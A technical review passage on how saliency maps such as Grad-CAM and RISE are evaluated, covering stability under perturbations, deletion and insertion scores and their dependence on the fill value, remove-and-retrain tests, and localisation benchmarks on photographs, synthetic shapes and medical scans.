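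*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that extra smoothing over noisy copies of the image made RISE maps significantly steadier but hardly affected Score-CAM. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that finds its weights by masking and has no random step. Some of RISE's remaining instability therefore seems to come from its random masks.

Averaging protects much less against a targeted change than against random noise, whose errors cancel because they point in different directions. A targeted change can push all the errors the same way. Grad-CAM's good scores under noise are therefore weak evidence that it would hold up against targeted changes like those Ghorbani and colleagues searched for.

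A useless map can also be stable. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the measure that Li and colleagues used, points out that a constant map gets a perfect score. Anani and colleagues found that on ResNet-18's last grid, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. These maps were the most stable in the comparison but no better than chance at finding the right object.

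Findings differ on how smoothing affects faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reviews work showing that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and other work proving that it increases faithfulness under certain assumptions. A trade-off between faithfulness and stability appears in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, which turned computer programs into eight types of image and made Grad-CAM maps for each. The type with the most faithful maps ranked seventh of the eight for stability. But the Spiral type was consistently weak on both, so an unstable map isn't necessarily faithful.

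### Shifts, flips and changes of brightness

This kind of noise is rare in practice, but photographs often differ in framing or lighting. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM but not RISE, with shifts, rotations, flips, blurring and colour changes. In these tests, the map should stay the same if the prediction does, once any shift, rotation or flip is undone. The map should change if the altered image changes the prediction, or if a version of the network from earlier in training gives a different prediction.

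They scored each requirement from 0 to 1 and combined the two as

$$\frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so it scores 0 overall. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods. In one example, it marked a bird's chest both before and after a left-right flip. Daroya and colleagues used structural similarity, which tends to favour smooth maps, but they report similar results with an ordinary correlation.

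Grad-CAM's weakness was that its maps varied too little on image datasets with many similar classes, such as 200 species of bird. One would expect a coarse map to fail here, because if two species differ only in a small chest marking, a patch over the whole chest looks right for both.

Grad-CAM's grid causes a separate problem with small shifts. If the cells are 32 pixels apart, moving the picture by 32 pixels moves the feature maps by exactly one cell, apart from effects at the edges, but a smaller shift doesn't correspond to a whole number of cells. In the simplest case, where an object activates only the nearest cell, moving the object 8 pixels at a time leaves the coloured patch in place for three moves out of four and shifts it by 32 pixels on the other. Real responses usually spread over several cells, which makes the jump more gradual. A RISE map isn't tied to a fixed grid, so it can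 follow the object.

A small change to the image can also change the network's output. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which shifting an image by one pixel sharply changed the confidence of VGG16 and ResNet50. A map that changes along with the output may be correct, so anyone testing a map with shifted images should also record the class score.

*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (2021) builds the requirement into training by adding a penalty when the Grad-CAM map of a transformed image doesn't match the transformed map of the original. This changes the network, so it can't make an existing classifier's maps steadier. The penalty also measures only agreement between maps, so a map that marks the wrong place in every version of an image would satisfy it.

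## Testing a map by removing and restoring pixels

Hiding the pixels a map ranks highest and measuring how far the class probability falls is a more direct test than checking the map's stability. Petsiuk and colleagues published two such scores with RISE, deletion and insertion. Both are meant to measure faithfulness, so neither requires outlines drawn by people.

### How the scores work

For the deletion score, a program first records the probability of the class for the whole image. It then sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, runs the network again, and continues down the ranking until no pixels remain. With $n$ equal steps and outputs $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the score is the area under the curve:

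$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2n}.$$

A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell early.

Suppose two maps rank the four quarters of a photograph differently. When the quarters are removed in the first map's order, the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.21. In the second map's order, it starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, for a score of 0.46. The first map is better because hiding its top-ranked quarter lowers the output to 0.3, while hiding the second map's lowers it only to 0.8. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so a nearly flat map gets the same score as a high-contrast one with the same ranking.

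The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the order the map ranks them. Here a high score is good, because it means a few pixels were enough to raise the class's probability again.

Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by replacing them with a constant value, because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image instead of a plain canvas. A region restored onto a plain canvas has a sharp outline, and the network may classify an oval one as a balloon. Starting from a blurred image makes such outlines fainter. They also mention that it gave every method a higher score, which isn't evidence that it measures faithfulness better.

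### The original comparison

The RISE paper reported these averages for ImageNet photographs in 2018. The sliding window is a form of occlusion.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

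RISE came first in every column. On ResNet50, its averages varied by less than 0.001 over three runs, so chance variation in its random masks doesn't explain its lead.

But the lead in deletion is small. If the probability stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0, a difference of 0.016 would mean the drop came about 780 pixels earlier, which is fewer pixels than one cell of ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid covers. The comparison also has no score for a random order of pixels, so it doesn't show how far any of the methods is from chance.

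### Masking judged by masking

A more basic objection is that the deletion score resembles the method it tests. RISE ranks pixels by setting them to zero and measuring the model's output, and the deletion score checks that ranking the same way.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this matters even for the simplest model, a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

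Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order starts with the largest $w_i x_i$. RISE produces this order if it masks each pixel independently and uses enough masks, because each pixel's score is then the average output plus $(1-p)\,w_i x_i$. Occlusion, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients produce the same order. If pixels are given random noise instead of being set to zero, the average effect depends only on $w_i$, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad are provably the best methods.

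For example, suppose one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Both rankings are valid, but a test that uses only one fill favours methods that use the same fill.

In a deep network, RISE doesn't always score better when the test fills in removed pixels the same way RISE does. Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a flamingo. RISE did better when they removed pixels by blurring them, but Grad-CAM did better when they used the fill that had produced the RISE map. They compared the maps on only one photograph, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

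### Dependence on the fill

The flamingo example also shows that which method does better can depend on the fill. In the same experiments, Brunke and colleagues found that the better method varied between photographs even when the fill stayed the same. Grad-CAM did better on a chimpanzee and RISE on a beacon. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first could also reverse the result.

They add that the scores don't account for the starting probability. If an image's probability starts at 0.4 and declines steadily to 0, the deletion score is 0.20. This is slightly better than the good map's score in the example above, although a steady decline suggests that the ranking carries little information. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tested Grad-CAM and other methods on a model that answers in text, corrects for this by rescaling the output, using a blank image and the original image as fixed reference points.

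Picard and colleagues did the largest test of how the fill affects deletion scores. They scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, using 11 fills that included zeros, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and the same was true with a vision transformer.

The insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't count this as an advantage. They measured how unusual each partly filled image was for the network by comparing the network's internal response to it with the responses to known images. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion begins with an image that is all fill, so a map scores well if the pixels it ranks highest quickly bring the image back into the normal range, whether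 or not they are the evidence for the class.

None of the fills that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image familiar. When used to fill the whole picture, most of them led the network to predict some class confidently. Realistic fills can also give a correct map a bad score. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map marks the snow, but a program that paints in a plausible background will replace it with more snow, so the probability stays high. Picard and colleagues instead propose an image optimised to leave the network's last layer with no input. It gave a better compromise than the standard fills, but each network needs its own image.

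Researchers haven't settled on one procedure. Saliency-R1 restores pixels to a blank canvas, while *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavily blurred picture for both the removal and restoration tests. Deletion scores of 0.15 in one paper and 0.20 in another therefore don't show which map is better.

### Why the scores disagree

Deletion and insertion can give different maps the better score, even with an ideal fill. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, with each head and each body in its own cell. The network outputs 1 if at least one whole dog is visible, and 0 otherwise. One map ranks the first dog's head and body above the second dog's. The other ranks both heads above both bodies.

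| Map | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One whole dog first | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Both heads first | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Deletion measures how much the model's output depends on the marked pixels, and insertion measures whether those pixels are enough to produce the output by themselves. Suppose an image contains two dogs, and one map marks one whole dog while a second marks both heads. The second map scores better on deletion, because removing both heads makes both dogs unrecognizable. The first scores better on insertion, because restoring one whole dog is enough to bring the class back.

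*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that such conflicts aren't always measurement errors. "Accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify what a map should show, so evaluators have to decide that from the map's purpose before choosing a score. A developer looking for everything that could trigger a false alarm would have a reason to prefer deletion. This argument is persuasive for the two dogs, but it doesn't justify a ranking that changes when removed pixels are filled with white instead of grey.

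In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) measured the disagreement on a small convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They scored plain gradients, gradient-times-input, two other pixel-level methods and an edge detector, but not Grad-CAM or RISE. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time from either end of the ranking, with the average colour or random colours.

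The two removal orders ranked the methods in opposite ways. Removing the least important pixels first should leave the output almost unchanged, and by that standard the edge detector was among the best, although it doesn't use the network. It ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and those usually contain little information.

Tomsett and colleagues also calculated whether a score ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

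$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Researchers often treat anything below about 0.65 as unreliable.

Alpha may also be low because one method really is better on some images and worse on others. In either case, an average over a dataset is little help in deciding which map to trust for the next photograph.

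For each method, Tomsett and colleagues also correlated, across images, the average fall in output when the most important pixels are removed first with the average fall when the least important are removed first. A good map should produce a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second, so the correlation should be negative if the scores measure the map's quality. All five correlations were positive, from 0.11 to 0.77, probably because the output falls easily for some images whichever pixels are removed, so the scores partly measure the image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their figures apply to one network and one dataset.

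### Retraining after removal

If a class's probability falls when half the pixels are grey, the cause may be the lost evidence or the fact that the image is unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduces ROAR (remove and retrain), a procedure meant to separate the two. It makes a map for every training and test image, removes the top-ranked share of pixels from each, and trains a new network on the altered images, so that grey patches are normal input. If the new network's accuracy is much lower, the removed pixels must have held information about the class. On artificial data where the informative inputs were known, accuracy didn't fall until some of those inputs were removed.

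ROAR takes a lot of computation because it requires training new networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed, five per combination in the original design. It also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular heatmap is faithful. And if several parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may stay high until all of them are removed, even if the original network used only one.

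More fundamentally, ROAR tests what a new network can learn, not what the old one used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates this with two-pixel images in which the label always equals the first pixel and the second is random. If a badly trained network relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks that pixel. Removing it doesn't lower a new network's accuracy, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that marks the first pixel for every network passes, although it contains no information about any of them.

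The shape of the removed area can also reveal what was there. If a map marks a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap, and the new network can learn to recognize the bird from its outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this shape strongly affected the results. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), reduces the effect and needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

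### What blur does to the scores

Removing a wide blob takes out neighbouring pixels whether or not the network used them. When a pixel-level map scatters its top-ranked pixels over a dog's face and those are removed, the pixels in between still show an eye and a nose. Removing a blob hides the whole face, so the output falls faster.

Song and colleagues measured this effect without using an attribution map. They removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the removed area.

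Song and colleagues then slightly blurred real attribution maps, which can't add information about the network. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR result 76 times and the ROAD result 78 times. However, it had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, which they attribute to the already low resolution of Grad-CAM's maps.

Grad-CAM's good results may therefore be partly due to its coarseness. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. Smoothing the detailed maps closed the gap. For networks that label every pixel of an image, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion tends to favour broad maps, and does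 not rank methods by insertion alone.

The deletion score also barely penalises blur. Suppose a map shows a round blob centred on a square object 10 pixels wide. The program removes pixels from the middle of the blob outwards, so it removes the whole object within about 160 pixels, or 0.3% of a 224 by 224 image, however wide the blob is. With a perfectly sharp map, it would take 100 pixels. If the centre of the blob is 16 pixels too far right and 16 too low, as can happen on a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, it takes about 2,800 pixels, or 5.5% of the image. A good deletion score is some evidence that the peak is in the right place, but it doesn't mean that the network used the whole coloured area.

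### Breast scans, factory images and half-trained networks

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. Patches were hidden by filling them with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which stops the network from using them. The table shows deletion scores for 116 test scans. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine the transformer's attention values with gradients.

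| Order of removal | Extremely dark | Darkest in scan | Extremely bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout trade places, but they are never more than 0.010 apart and their confidence intervals overlap, so either could be ahead. The first column gives stronger evidence that the replacement matters. With the extremely dark fill, all the methods are close to a random order, probably because the filled patches look so unnatural that the order of removal hardly matters. With attention masking, Grad-CAM is far better than random. Researchers who used only the dark fill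 could have dismissed a map that works. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the results may not carry over to more accurate ones.

Jia and colleagues used RISE as a control in their audit of factory inspection. They first explained each of four networks with a method suited to its design. They used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention values through all the layers, for ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM for the other three. They then explained all four with RISE, using 4,000 masks. If the networks differed in how compactly they use evidence, the RISE scores should differ as well. The table gives deletion scores for silicon wafers and photographs of manufactured objects.

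| Network | Wafers, built-in method | Same, blurred fill | Wafers, RISE | Objects, built-in method | Objects, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

On the wafers, the gap between the networks almost vanished under RISE, which served as a control, so Jia and colleagues reasonably attribute the gap to the built-in methods. The RISE results also show that the Grad-CAM maps ranked pixels far less well than they could have, at least with a fill of zeros. But RISE used zeros too, and Jia and colleagues repeated the test with a blurred fill only for the built-in methods. Changing the fill was enough to move ViT-Tiny from first place to third.

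On the photographs of objects, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it, and finer masks didn't fix this. The fill may be the cause. DenseNet121 averaged 0.94 on both deletion in RISE's order and insertion, which here began with an empty image. The network apparently classified nearly blank images as "defective", so hiding a defect could hardly lower the probability. Anyone using RISE as a control should first check how the network classifies the fill alone.

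A better classifier doesn't necessarily have more faithful maps. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. For Grad-CAM, they measured faithfulness by the correlation between the importance of the removed pixels and the change in the prediction.

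This correlation had no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures. The paper's summary reports that explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more faithful as training progressed, but those explanations came from CRAFT, a method based on learned concepts. Grad-CAM maps of VGG16 became more concentrated as accuracy rose, without a matching gain in faithfulness. Göller and colleagues used only one faithfulness measure for Grad-CAM, and a noisy measure could hide a real trend. Still, their results give a developer no reason to expect that training a network for longer will make its Grad-CAM maps more faithful.

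## Comparing a map with a known location

Deletion and insertion scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Comparing a map with a known location avoids this problem, because the network receives only the original image.

A researcher can get a known location by having annotators outline the object, which shows what a person would mark. To establish what the network must have used, the researcher can instead design the images so that only one place contains the answer. A faithful map can miss an annotator's outline completely, though people often take a match with the outline as evidence of what the network used.

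### The object and the evidence

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A faithful map of this classifier would include some of the road, so it would be counted as wrong when compared with the car's outline. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a program that marks the largest object in every photograph would match many outlines without using the network.

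In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) worked with a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. In one case, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". The picture also contained a small brown cylinder, and the maps indicate that the network had used it instead of the ball. All 11 maps scored 0 against the outline of the ball, including those that explained the mistake correctly. Arras and colleagues therefore compare methods only on questions the network answered correctly.

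### How much each measure penalises blur

Four measures are common. The box test draws a box around the bright part of the map and computes its intersection over union with the annotator's box. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the annotated area. The other two, which Arras and colleagues introduced, are

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}.$$

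Here $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, $K$ is the number of pixels in $G$, $R_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ pixels with the highest values. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the outline. Rank accuracy is the share of the pixels in $T_K$ that lie inside it.

The table applies all four to a square object 32 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image. The first map marks exactly the object. The second has one active cell in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid. The third is the spot that RISE produces for a single decisive pixel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second and third maps are centred on the object. The boxes enclose everything above 15% of the maximum, as in the Grad-CAM paper.

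| Measure | Exact map | Grad-CAM spot | RISE spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Rank accuracy | 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mass accuracy | 1 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Overlap of boxes | 1 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Blur has no effect on the pointing game score and little effect on rank accuracy. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call the pointing game "extremely loose" because a single pixel decides the result. Mass accuracy and box overlap fall sharply as the spot widens. ImageNet's usual rule requires an overlap of at least 0.5, so both spots would fail. A single active cell on VGG16's finer 14 by 14 grid would pass, with an overlap of 0.72.

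Mass accuracy is unsuitable for RISE maps without rescaling, because irrelevant pixels in a raw map have a value equal to the model's average output, and they far outnumber the relevant ones. In the example above, the raw map has a mass accuracy of 0.03, barely more than the 0.02 of a flat map.

Box overlap and rank accuracy also penalise a map for marking only part of an object. If a network recognises a dog by its face, a map that marks only the face is right, but it covers too little of the dog to score well. Mass accuracy and the pointing game don't penalise such a map.

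Every measure needs a chance level for comparison. A flat map's mass accuracy and a random map's expected rank accuracy both equal the share of the image inside the outline. Arras and colleagues point out that always choosing the centre of the image does well in the pointing game, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

### Early results on photographs

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM with bounding boxes on ImageNet and compared it with CAM on a modified VGG16. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. The table gives error rates in percent.

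| Error | Grad-CAM, VGG16 | CAM, modified VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Class, top guess | 30.38 | 33.40 |
| Class or box, top guess | 56.51 | 57.20 |
| Class or box, best of five guesses | 46.41 | 45.14 |

Grad-CAM has the lower error for the top guess because its network classifies better. Among the images classified correctly, Grad-CAM placed the box correctly in 62.5% (43.49% of all images out of 69.62%) and CAM in 64.3% (42.80% out of 66.60%). The result still supports using Grad-CAM in practice, since it located objects about as well as CAM without any retraining. Simonyan and colleagues' pixel gradients had an error of 61.12% on the same unmodified VGG16.

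Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE with the pointing game on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO. The table gives the percentage of hits. The last column is for c-MWP, a method that traces the class score back through the network's layers.

| Network and photographs | RISE | CAM | c-MWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.3 | – | 80.0 |
| VGG16, COCO | 50.7 | – | 49.6 |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.9 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
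| ResNet50, COCO | 55.6 | 58.4 | 57.4 |

The comparison doesn't include Grad-CAM, but the CAM column should apply to it, because the two maps have the same brightest point on a ResNet50. If so, Grad-CAM located objects slightly better than RISE on this network, with far less computation. The figures for COCO are much lower, probably because its objects are smaller and more numerous.

Selvaraju and colleagues changed the pointing game for their own test. They made maps for the network's five most probable classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. Unlike the original, this version penalises maps for absent classes, but some hits now depend on the size of a map's maximum rather than its location.

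They also compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked when answering questions about pictures. Over 1,374 question-picture pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136. It is hard to say whether that is too low, because the network may have relied on different parts of the picture than people do.

### Questions about coloured shapes

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, comes closer to providing a ground truth. Its 10,000 computer-generated pictures each show 3 to 10 shapes on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", which the network can answer only by finding that sphere. The network correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions like this one.

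The surface is the same in every picture, so it contains no useful information. A shadow might reveal an object's shape, but the outlines exclude shadows. To check whether this mattered, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. In most cases the scores of the best methods rose by a few hundredths or less, and Grad-CAM's stayed about the same.

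The table gives average scores for all correctly answered simple questions and for those about an object larger than 1,000 pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best overall.

| Method | Mass, all objects | Mass, large objects | Rank, all objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
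| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy over all objects was only 0.01, so on at least half of the questions, almost none of its brightest pixels fell on the object. These scores may slightly overstate Grad-CAM's accuracy, because Arras and colleagues left out the questions for which its map was empty.

Blur explains only part of this. The pictures are 128 pixels wide and the last grid is 7 by 7, so each cell is about 18 pixels wide and covers about 330 pixels, while the small objects average 189 pixels. If only one cell were active and it were centred on a small square object, upsampling would leave about 37% of the map's mass inside the object's outline. For a square object of 1,000 pixels, 96% would fall inside, but Grad-CAM averaged only 29% for objects of at least that size. Only 32% of its mass lay on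 any object. The objects together cover 16% of the average picture, so a flat map would have scored 16%, half as much as Grad-CAM.

Arras and colleagues blame the averaging of gradients, and the network's design makes this plausible. Its convolutional layers process only the picture, so the last 24 feature maps are the same for every question about it. The question can influence the Grad-CAM map only through the 24 weights. If a picture contains two metal spheres that activate the same feature maps, no set of weights can highlight one without the other. The later layers can distinguish the spheres because they combine pairs of cells with the question, but averaging the gradients discards that information.

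The comparison didn't include HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each cell and would have been a good test of this explanation. If the explanation is right, Grad-CAM's poor score is weak evidence of how it performs on a standard ResNet50, where averaging the gradients changes nothing. Arras and colleagues also left out RISE because they concentrated on methods without a random step.

The ranking is almost the reverse of Adebayo and colleagues' results, in which Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network's weights is too far removed from explaining a real prediction to be a good way to rank methods. But both results can be right, because a map can pass a randomisation test and still mark the wrong shape. Guided backpropagation may do well here because the question makes the network ignore most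 of the picture, much as Yona and Greenfeld's network learned to ignore the baboon next to the espresso. Nobody randomised the weights of this network, so it isn't known whether guided backpropagation would have failed the test on it.

### The object and its distinguishing feature

An outline of the whole object is still a crude standard if only one feature separates the classes. Tjoa and Guan drew artificial cells in ten classes and gave each picture two pixel labels, one for the cell's body and one for the feature that distinguishes its class. Some cells are circles, either plain or with a bar or plus sign inside. Others are rectangles that differ only in border colour, or circles with one, three or eight tails. The tenth class has no cell. A pixel counts as correct only if the map gives it the right label, with higher values standing for the distinguishing feature.

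The tests covered eight methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but neither plain Grad-CAM nor RISE, on three networks that classified 95% to 99% of the pictures correctly. Most maps traced the edges of the cells and left their interiors blank, so they missed much of the labelled area. Guided Grad-CAM marked some of the relevant places, often only faintly along the borders, and lowering the threshold did little to improve its score.

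These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labels mark what the designers thought the network should use. A network doesn't have to use the body of a cell, so a map that leaves it blank may be right. A plain circle also differs from a circle with a bar only in lacking the bar, so there is no obvious pixel to mark. The questions in CLEVR-XAI are a better test in this respect, because the network can't answer them without using the object.

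### Finding a shortcut

Developers often want to know whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training images but not elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which Grad-CAM helped. They trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 search-engine images of each. The network did well on other images from the search engine but classified only 82% of a separate test set correctly.

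The Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hair, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

The improvement after retraining is good evidence that the shortcut was real. It is less clear how much the map helped developers find it. A patch over a face doesn't show that gender is the problem, and the pattern of mistakes would have suggested that without any map. A fair test would compare developers who have the maps with developers who have only the list of mistakes.

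Experimenters can also plant a shortcut and check whether people notice it. Tjoa and Guan describe an earlier experiment, from work on concept activation vectors, in which captions naming the class were printed on the pictures. Some networks used the caption and others used only the picture. Heatmaps helped people only marginally in telling which networks used the caption, and sometimes misled them. A caption has a clear position in the picture, so it should be one of the easier shortcuts for a heatmap to reveal. The Mechanical Turk study of Guided Grad-CAM didn't test this, because neither of its networks had a planted fault.

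According to Arras and colleagues, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) altered the training data, the test data or the weights, and compared the new maps with the original ones or with known masks. Comparing a map with a mask is a more demanding test than scrambling alone, because it checks whether the map highlights the right place and not only whether it changes.

### Lesions and their size

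In medicine, a radiologist usually draws the outline. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, a 2026 paper by Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, cites earlier medical comparisons that found large differences between attribution methods and limited agreement with the annotated disease. Individual studies sometimes report much better results, partly because they use more lenient measures.

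Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net* and judged that 95 corresponded completely or partly to the expected abnormality. Counting partial matches favours wide patches, which are likely to touch the abnormality somewhere. Nine maps showed attention to artefacts, and since only 5 maps did not match, at least 4 of those 9 must have counted as matches.

The lung cancer study *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a pointing accuracy of 0.91 and an average overlap of 0.72 with the lesions that radiologists had outlined. This is a very close fit. A patch with the same shape and centre as the lesion would have to be less than 18% wider to reach 0.72, and Draelos and Carin's Grad-CAM maps had an overlap of only about 0.3 with objects in ordinary photographs. The lung cancer maps missed or barely marked the lesion in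 three to five cases, typically nodules that were under 3 millimetres or faint and near the edge of the lung. The maps are therefore least useful for the nodules on which a radiologist most needs a second opinion, because a radiologist could easily overlook them too.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, by Cedro and Chlebus (2026), shows the effect of network size most clearly. They trained 11 networks on photographs of pets, chest X-rays with and without COVID-19, and chest X-rays with and without pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The table shows Grad-CAM's rank accuracy for seven of the networks. The first row gives the average share of the image inside the outline, which is roughly what a random map would score.

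| Network | Pets | COVID-19 | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.368 | 0.258 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.411 | 0.253 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.458 | 0.266 | 0.017 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.383 | 0.221 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.368 | 0.323 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.315 | 0.203 | 0.016 |

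The scores fall from left to right partly because the outlines get smaller, which lowers a random map's score too. But the maps for pets and COVID-19 scored at least somewhat better than random, while those for pneumothorax mostly did not.

Blur may contribute to the low scores, since the average pneumothorax outline covers 709 pixels, less than one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, but it can't fully explain them. If a compact lesion of that size activated only the nearest cell and lay as far as possible from the cell's centre, 16 pixels to the side and 16 pixels up or down, the rank accuracy would still be about 0.14, ten times the chance level. Maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients, which have a value for every pixel, also scored no more than 0.033.

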